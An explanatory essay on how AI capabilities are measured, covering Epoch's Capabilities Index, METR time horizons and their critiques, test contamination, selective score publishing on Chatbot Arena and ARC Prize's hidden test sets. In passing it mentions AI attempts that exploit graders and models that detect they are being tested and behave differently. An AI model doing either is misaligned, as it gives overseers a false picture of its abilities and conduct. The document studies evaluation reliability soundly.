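K links the two tests because it took both. It scored 50% on test X, so its ability equals the difficulty of X, which we can set at 0. It scored 27% on test Y, so Y is one point harder, with a difficulty of 1. H scored 73% on X, which puts it one point above X, and J scored 50% on Y, which puts it level with Y. Both therefore have an ability of 1, although H's score is 23 percentage points higher. Without K, we could not tell whether J scored lower than H because it is weaker or because Y is harder.

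With real data, a computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the results. Only the differences between abilities and difficulties affect the predictions, so the evaluator must set the zero point and unit by convention. Tasks with a difficulty close to a system's ability are the most informative, because results near 0% or 100% barely change as ability changes.

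The simplest version of the model assumes that a single number describes a system's ability, so that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every system. If test Y contains images and K has unusually poor vision, K's low score will make Y look harder than it is, and the model will then rate J too highly for doing better. The model also assumes that, once we know a system's ability, its result on one task gives no further information about its result on another. Near-duplicate tasks break this assumption and make the estimates look more precise than they are.

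The distances between systems on the ability scale also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. An evaluator could stretch part of the scale and change the curve to match, which would alter those distances without changing the order of the systems or any of the predictions. A claim that ability is rising twice as fast as before therefore needs more support than a claim that one system is better than another.

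### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI applies this method to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and by June 2026 it combined scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models have been tested on all of them, and old benchmarks become too easy for new models. Models tested on several benchmarks link them, as K does in the example, so the index can compare models released years apart.

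According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Epoch first collects the scores and leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. It then fits the formula above, using a model's expected score on a benchmark instead of the probability of success. The fit is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each ability and difficulty. It also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Finally, Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150, and publishes a 90% interval for every other model. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't build in a rising trend.

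Epoch compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI is ARC Prize's first set of puzzles. The 130 row in this table follows from Epoch's formula.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 130 | 23% | 4% |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
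| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same 20-point gain in ability thus adds 36 percentage points to the WeirdML score and 68 to the ARC-AGI score. Progress that looks steady on WeirdML would look like a leap to someone who followed only ARC-AGI.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest ECI scores (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The two models that fix the scale are 20 points apart and came out in June 2024 and August 2025, which is a rise of about 17 points a year. Epoch chose the size of a point, so that rate is mainly useful for comparison with other periods. Anthropic has its own index, the AECI. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic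 Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). That ratio doesn't depend on the size of a point, but it measures faster growth in ability only if equal distances along the scale represent equal gains.

The choice of benchmarks affects the ECI much like weights would, although nobody sets its weights by hand. If most of the benchmarks test mathematics and programming, a model's score can rise a long way without the model improving at anything else. Hong also had six models, including the two leaders, do real work tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

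### Difficulty measured in human time

An ECI of 150 means little to someone who doesn't know the index. METR measures a task's difficulty in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

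The formula is almost the same as before:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the system's 50% time horizon. The logarithm turns each doubling of task length into one step of difficulty. The ECI derives task difficulties from the models' scores, whereas METR fixes them in advance from human times and estimates only h and the slope a for each system.

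METR gets those human times by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long, while the ordinary average would be 2.5 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own checks of the task.

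METR then runs the system six times on each task, looks for attempts that exploited the grader, and fits the curve to the results. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the calculation many times with random resamples of the tasks and attempts.

Suppose a system has a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. The curve gives these success rates:

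| Task length for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 2 hours | 77% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which P is 0.8. The natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2 is 1.386, and dividing it by the slope gives 2.31 doublings. The 80% horizon is therefore 8/2^2.31, or about 1.6 hours. The same calculation for 99% gives 2.4 minutes. If the system's 50% horizon doubled to 16 hours, its success rate on 8-hour tasks would rise only from 50% to 65%.

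The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, not how long the system can work. According to METR, agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems also still count as one-hour tasks, not as a single long task.

A system's success rate can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that included GPT-5's estimated horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks are in the first group can rely on the system for those tasks far more than the 50% figure suggests.

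### The estimates of 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a January 2026 revision increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Although the models had not changed, the estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5, from 138 to 214 minutes, and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days.

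Within months, the new tasks were also too easy. In March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the figure literally. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% is near or beyond the longest length tested, so one or two results can change the estimate a lot. By May, METR had warned that it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

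METR responded with a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks. It estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, they would grow a little over threefold in a year.

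According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and tasks that were more open-ended. The 27-hour figure applies only to work that can be checked. Models were also improving at tasks that are hard to score, but they remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

The doubling time is more certain than the 27-hour horizon, but it is still rough. November's doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls within January's interval for models released since 2023. January's estimate for models released since 2024 was even shorter, at 89 days. The November figure alone is therefore not evidence that growth sped up during 2026. Leading models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025, so a rise to 27 hours over the next 20 months means one doubling every 4.2 months, which is a similar rate.

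A separate set of estimates supports the view that the growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than their absolute length. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons on the WeirdML problems and finds that they double every 4.8 months (3.8 to 5.8), but they are several times as long as METR's. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on WeirdML |
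|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | 24 minutes (4–51) |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) | 14.5 hours (8.6–24.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours (5.3–66) | 37.7 hours (21.6–62.4) |

### Too few long tasks

METR's graph of horizons against release dates has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Critics think the data don't justify relying on it so heavily.

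*How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for models at the time. Most were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, which developers were already training their models to do. A developer could collect more problems of those kinds and train a model on them, and one or two extra successes could lengthen the model's time horizon considerably.

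METR (2026) largely accepted this in a January reply to its critics. It said that the number of long tasks had become a problem, that its error bars had historically covered about a factor of two in each direction, and that it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. The January revision helped by reducing the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

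The training problem is harder to solve because developers can train systems on any task that a program can grade. To keep results on such tasks from overstating ability in real work, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the developers do, which it admits is hard.

### Mostly software

A horizon describes performance on a particular kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other fields, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential growth across fields, but horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. In its January reply, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

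A horizon may not be a useful measure for some kinds of work. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer test consists of paid freelance programming jobs. METR notes that the price of a job, which one would expect to rise with the time it takes, did not correlate with a model's success rate. METR says it still doesn't know why.

Even within software and research, tests differ from ordinary work. METR describes its tasks as self-contained and clearly specified, and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee, not for someone who already knows the project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the difference with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. He used models' ECI scores to predict their METR horizons at 80% success. The predictions were 33 times the horizon that OpenAI's data implied for the same model,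 and 41 times the horizon that Google's data implied. For the most capable models of September, he predicted a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure must have been about 12 minutes.

The comparison is a useful warning, but it exaggerates the gap. The long horizons are extrapolated from another index, so errors in the extrapolation add to any real difference between tests and work. Using an 80% success rate also widens the gap, because success in real work seems to fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so the 80% horizon can be tiny. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon on that work must therefore have been a few hours, or roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Some requests may also be impossible for anyone, which lowers the success rate even on short tasks.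 Naam discusses this objection himself.

A tenfold difference is still large, and it is a reason not to read the horizon as the length of job an employer could hand over to AI. METR agrees on this point. It says that some work needs a success rate above 98% before automation is worthwhile, and that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work AI can do.

### Human times from small samples

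Most of METR's tasks have only a few successful human attempts, and people had completed timed attempts at just five of the 31 tasks in the January set that take at least eight hours. METR also leaves failed attempts out of its averages, on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. This probably makes some tasks look shorter than they are, because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish.

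ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

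The doubling time is so stable because an error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change it. If every task took twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double but the rate of growth would stay the same. METR similarly argues that random errors matter little when tasks range from seconds to many hours.

An error confined to the long tasks would not cancel out. Suppose leading models appeared to go from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months, but METR's guesses for the longest tasks were twice the true length. The real increase would be to 13.5 hours, and the doubling time would be 5.3 months instead of 4.2. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this possibility because most of the long tasks' times are guesses. ErnestScribbler describes a related bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short, and horizons would appear to grow more slowly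 than they did. The public data can't settle whether this happened.

### The shape of the curve

METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption. He combined item response theory with a spline, a type of flexible curve, using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Thirty-minute tasks were therefore hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones, and raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian's estimates also predicted results better under proper scoring rules.

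This finding means that much of the growth in horizons between 2023 and early 2025 took place where growth was easy, since GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and leading models reached an hour in early 2025. The flat stretch can't explain the growth since then, which has all been above 30 minutes.

METR had already recommended a spline for anyone with enough tasks, especially for horizons at success rates other than 50%. Its own curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. If a new model improved only on very long tasks, the fitted curve would become flatter, and the 80% horizon could fall even though the model was no worse at any task. METR kept the simpler curve partly because it is easier to understand and partly because METR had too few tasks to support many more parameters.

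No choice of curve can give a reliable horizon at very high success rates. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

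Two tasks can each take a person an hour, one because it requires specialist knowledge and the other because it involves a long chain of simple steps. A time horizon treats them as equally difficult, so it would poorly predict the performance of a system that knows a great deal but loses track of long chains.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) rates each task on 18 scales instead of one. The scales cover abilities such as reasoning and attention, several fields of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the task is. Each runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and beyond, with a written description of every level. A language model used these descriptions to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks.

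The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. For each model and scale, they worked out how success fell as the demand rose, and defined the model's ability as the level at which it would succeed half the time. Item response theory uses the same 50% point, but here the written descriptions fix the scale. Adding a new model or benchmark therefore doesn't change what level 3 means, whereas it can shift the estimates in an index such as the ECI.

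To predict whether a system will answer a new question correctly, an evaluator rates the question's demands and gives the ratings to a statistical model trained on the system's earlier results. For example, a hypothetical system with an ability of 4 in scientific knowledge and 2 in reasoning will probably pass a question that demands 3 in knowledge and 1 in reasoning. It will probably fail one that demands 1 in knowledge and 4 in reasoning, even if people find the two questions equally hard.

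Microsoft, where some of the researchers work, reports that such predictions are about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. Predictions based on the ratings were also better than those from two methods that used the text of the questions, with the largest advantage on tasks and benchmarks that were not in the predictor's training data. The evidence comes from questions with short answers and from older models. An agent that works for many hours can fail because of one early mistake, and the demands of such work are harder to rate in advance, so the method still needs to be tested on tasks as long as METR's.

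## Scores raised by exposure to the test

A task's difficulty for a system depends partly on how well the developers have prepared the system for it. The training data may contain the answers, or thousands of similar tasks. Someone who knew the tasks may have built the harness, or the developer may have tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Any of these can raise the score. Practice on similar tasks may also teach the system something it can use elsewhere, but memorised answers don't help with other tasks.

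### Answers in the training data

Language models learn from text collected from the web, which includes many published tests and their solutions. Suppose a system can solve half of a test's tasks without having seen the answers, and has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of all the tasks. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, instead of 50%.

Evaluators can estimate this effect by writing a new test that matches the old one as closely as possible. Zhang and colleagues (2024) did so for GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned about a thousand new problems, which people found roughly as hard as the originals. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, but many leading models did almost as well as on the originals. The drop tended to be larger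 for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original problems, which suggests that these models had partly memorised it.

A lower score on a new version of a test doesn't always mean that the old score was inflated. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a photo-recognition benchmark, and accuracy fell by 11% to 14%. But models that did better on the old photos also did better on the new ones, by an even larger margin. The researchers concluded that the new photos were slightly harder, not that a decade of reusing the old ones had inflated the scores.

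### Training on similar tasks

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's static puzzles, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A language model receives the grids as digits from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" while reasoning about a puzzle. Both colours were right, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its colour code. A model that matched ten colours to ten digits at random would get both right once in 90 tries on average.

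The model had therefore almost certainly learned from ARC material. This doesn't show that it had seen the hidden puzzles, because the public ones use the same code. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether Google had trained on the material deliberately or how much this training had raised the score.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could prepare a model for the test's hidden puzzles even if none had leaked. The model writes new puzzles in the style of the test and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times could give the model practice on something close to almost any hidden puzzle.

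Competition results show that hidden puzzles give little protection against this kind of practice. The 2025 winner, which relied heavily on computer-generated puzzles, scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2's fully private set. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the rise, because ARC Prize keeps this set away from commercial models and the winning systems can run offline. Much of the rise may come from better underlying models or from better preparation for this kind of puzzle.

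Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, directly measured the effect of training on data similar to the test. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They trained three copies of a small model in the same way, except that Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to check wider ability.

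| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard but did not improve the MMLU score. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts and no human voters, so the result doesn't show the same gain on the Arena itself. The MMLU comparison also has a weakness, because practice at conversation could make a model better at answering open questions everywhere without helping it with multiple-choice questions. Open questions from another source would have been a better check.

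Exposure to similar material can also lower a score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common errors, one of which was mistaking an unfamiliar game for one the model knew from training.

### Knowledge in the harness

The knowledge in a harness can also come from another model. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that completed all 183 levels of the public games. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% on the same games using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. That score is weak evidence of how well Gemini would explore a game without a manual.

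ARC Prize calls preparation for particular public games "task-specific overfitting" and preparation for ARC-AGI-3 games in general "domain-specific overfitting". The latter comes from either practice on similar games or a harness with built-in strategies. Testing on unpublished games prevents most task-specific overfitting but not domain-specific overfitting.

### Publishing the best of many scores

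A developer can also raise its published score without preparing any model for the test, by submitting several versions and choosing which result to publish. In early 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased Meta models on the Arena shortly before Llama 4's release, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's vision leaderboard.

The Arena turns votes into scores with a formula much like the one in item response theory. The chance that one model beats another depends on the difference between their scores, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes. Each score contains some random error, so the highest of several scores is likely to be inflated by luck.

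Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where most of them worked. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. This is true, but a developer who publishes the higher score benefits from that noise.

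The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it but describe the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In LMArena's own simulation, the gain from luck was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%.

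The gain from picking the best of several versions is larger when there are fewer votes. The two identical copies' scores each had a margin of error of about 21 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points above their average.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in defence of the Arena, argues that the simulation by Singh and colleagues mixed luck with real differences between versions. It also argues that if a developer tests ten versions and releases the one people prefer, users get a better model, and that helping developers choose is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good argument for private testing, but the testing shows only that Arena voters prefer the chosen version.

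LMArena also argues that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes arrive after release. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. But if the score counted 2,000 earlier votes and 2,000 new ones equally, about half of the lucky gain would remain.

The software developer Simon Willison criticised the Arena's first public response for not addressing the unpublished scores. Those scores would show how often a company's models do well, and hiding them encourages companies to keep submitting versions until one scores highly. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can test as many versions as capacity allows. But Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories, so developers did not all make equal use of this option.

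Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. With every score published, readers could judge how much a developer had gained from selection. Competitions can use a second hidden set for the final ranking, as the 2025 ARC Prize did. Teams saw their scores on the first hidden set during the contest, but a lucky score there was unlikely to carry over to the second.

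### Defences and their limits

*ARC-AGI-3* divides the games into three sets.

| Set | Games | Who has access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Everyone | Developers can prepare for every game |
| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize, which shows them to commercial models | Games could leak through the companies' servers |
| Fully private | 55 | ARC Prize and a few partners, for the competition | ARC Prize can't use them on commercial models without exposing them |

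ARC Prize considers the risk of a leak from the semi-private set small. If a system were run on both hidden sets and did much better on the semi-private one, that would suggest a leak. This check would work for systems that run offline, but using it on a commercial model would send the fully private games to the company that runs the model.

The hidden puzzles in the earlier tests were similar to the public ones, so practice on the public puzzles also helped with the hidden ones. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers deliberately gave the hidden games different mechanics from the public ones. They also kept most of the games hidden, with more than four for each public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for each private one.

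Although the public and hidden games differ, they all share a format. A developer could generate thousands of games in that format with mechanics it invented, some of which might resemble the hidden ones. The differences between the sets also make score gaps harder to interpret. If a system does much better on the public games than on the hidden ones, its developer may have prepared for the public games, or the hidden games may be harder.

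Evaluators can also use tasks written after a model's training data ends. The model can't have memorised these, but later models might, once developers collect new training data. The Arena gets new tasks continuously because users enter prompts every day, though some of these repeat earlier prompts. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 conversations and found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. The mix of prompts also changes. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model's score could change because the prompts had changed.

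Outside verification prevents a company from misreporting its own results. ARC Prize certifies scores on its hidden sets under its ARC Prize Verified programme. But an outside tester sees only the model's answers, so it can't tell whether the developer trained the model on a million similar games. The tester may also depend on the companies it tests. ARC Prize announced the programme together with its first donations from AI laboratories. The Arena, another outside tester, had rules that allowed companies to leave scores unpublished.

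Even with hidden tasks and outside testers, models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

### When practice becomes ability

An exam result still counts if the student has worked through past papers. Similarly, a model that practised on millions of varied games and could then play almost any new game would have a real and useful ability. ARC Prize objects to such preparation because its official leaderboard is meant to show how systems handle problems they were not prepared for. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, a system also gets less credit for a skill that took more practice. Someone who wants to know only what a system can do has no reason to discount its score for practice, but does need to know how wide a range of tasks the skill covers.

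An experiment could test how far the benefit of practising on ARC-like games extends. A developer would train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they practise on such games, then give both copies new tasks that become less and less like the practice. The tasks might start with unseen games in the same format, move on to games with similar rules but described in words, and end with unfamiliar software without a manual. Both copies would take the same tasks, so a difference in difficulty couldn't explain a gap between their scores. If the practised copy kept its lead throughout, the practice would have built a broad ability. If the lead disappeared when the format changed, the copy would have learned mainly the format.

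Outsiders can't run this experiment on a commercial model, but they can compare its scores on tests with different formats. ARC Prize lists these results from autumn 2026.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The first two models' results are what we would expect if they had practised mainly on static puzzles. But the games also require exploration and memory, which the puzzles do not, and a model could lack those abilities even if it had no special practice on puzzles. The harness also affects scores, since GPT-6.2 reached 100% only with the provider adapter.

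GPT-6.2 did well in both formats. This may reflect broad ability, but the model may also have had practice in both, because the public games had been available for eight months. A stronger test would use a model released before anyone outside the test's design team had seen the new format. ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports is due in early 2027, will allow such a test. However, its designers want it to test the invention of new ideas, so a low score might show only that a model is poor at inventing. To find out whether practice had inflated the ARC-AGI-3 scores, the designers would need a new format that tests the same abilities as the games and is about as hard for people.

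## Which gains count as evidence of progress

A higher score is evidence of a rise in a system's general ability only to the extent that the score would have been less likely without that rise. Practice on similar tasks, a richer harness, a bigger budget and luck can also raise a score, so an observer has to consider how likely they were to produce the same gain.

### How far a gain should change a belief

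Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the gain if general ability rose / probability of the gain if it did not)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. In the invented example below, an observer starts with even odds (1 to 1) that a new model has more general ability than the last one. The observer then looks at a popular public test and a set of unseen tasks of a new kind.

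| | Chance of a gain if general ability rose | Chance of a gain if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a gain | Belief after no gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public test | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 57% | 33% |
| Unseen tasks of a new kind | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% | 31% |

The public test is more likely than the unseen tasks to register a real improvement, but a gain on it is only weak evidence of one, because developers prepare for public tests and would probably have raised the score anyway. A gain on the unseen tasks multiplies the odds of a real improvement by six. On the public test, the absence of a gain is more informative than a gain, because a developer that can't raise even a familiar score has probably not made a more capable model.

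Nobody knows these probabilities for a real test, but estimating them requires an observer to name the other possible explanations for a gain. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% was measured with the standard harness on hidden games, so a richer harness or memorised answers are unlikely to explain it. Astra may still have been trained on thousands of games in the same format, so the likelihood ratio is probably lower than it would be for a kind of task that no developer had seen.

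Several gains are stronger evidence than one only if they have separate causes. If gains on ten public tests were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.33, together they would multiply the odds by about 17. But one round of training on exam-style questions could raise all ten scores, and the ten gains would then be little stronger evidence than one. Similarly, agreement between two indexes may add little evidence if both use the kinds of task that developers train for.

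In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated at about the time developers introduced reasoning models and made heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. But one of its four measures, built from the WeirdML V2 machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this may be because the test gives a model only five chances to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. If this explanation is right, some of the acceleration on the other measures came from practice under conditions similar to theirs, but one exception among four measures is too little evidence to confirm it.

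### Saturation and the shape of a trend

Even when a gain is real, its size in percentage points depends on how close scores already are to the test's floor or ceiling. Understanding AI traces this for MMLU, on which random guessing scores 25%. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a system can't score much above 93% by answering correctly.

| Model | MMLU score | Distance below 93% |
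|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32.4% | 60.6 points |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 43.9% | 49.1 points |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86.4% | 6.6 points |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 88.7% | 4.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 90.2% | 2.8 points |

The MMLU score rose by 42.5 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but by only 3.8 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. The second gain still closed more than half of the remaining distance to the maximum, so its small size doesn't show that progress had nearly stopped after 2023. The test had little room left to measure further improvement, and AI companies later stopped reporting MMLU scores.

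When a test saturates, evaluators move to a harder one, and the switch also distorts how progress appears. In the next example, ability rises by one unit a year. Scores on both tests follow the curve from item response theory with a slope of 1.5, and the new test is four units harder.

| Year | Ability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 82% | 1% |
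| 3 | 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 99% | 18% |
| 5 | 5 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 6 | 6 | 99.9% | 82% |

Although ability rises at the same rate throughout, both tests seem to show a slowdown between years 2 and 3. The old test's score rises by 13 points because it has little room left to improve, and the new test's score rises by 4 because almost every task is still too hard. Two years later, the new test's score rises by 32 points in a single year, which looks like a breakthrough.

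The way designers choose tasks can exaggerate later gains in score. Suppose they try 1,000 tasks on a current model, which has a 30% chance of solving each one, and keep only the tasks it fails. The model's recorded score on the finished test is 0%. If the same model takes the test again, it will score about 30%, because it still has a 30% chance of solving each task. A slightly newer model could then appear to have jumped from 0% to 35%, although about 30 of those points come from how the tasks were chosen.

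An evaluator can avoid both illusions by running several older models on the new test after choosing its tasks, and by keeping the old test in use alongside it for a few generations of models. The overlap also lets the evaluator put both tests on one scale of difficulty.

### Tests made of paid work

Some evaluators measure how much real work AI can do instead of inventing tasks for it. The idea goes back to Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, who in 2005 proposed an "employment test" that measures progress by the share of paid jobs machines can do acceptably. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2011) quotes his reasoning that human-level AI would imply that most of the tasks people do for pay could be automated.

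A generally intelligent system could automate many jobs, but a thousand specialised programs could also automate a thousand jobs without any of them being generally intelligent. Nilsson therefore argued for a general-purpose system that could learn and be taught any of these jobs, starting with minimal, although extensive, built-in abilities. Automation by one system that learned each job is much stronger evidence of generality, as measured by the likelihood ratio, than the same amount of automation by many purpose-built systems.

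OpenAI's GDPval is a partial version of the employment test. It draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to US output. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work and supplied the finished products, mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides. At the launch in September 2025, other professionals judging blind rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December.

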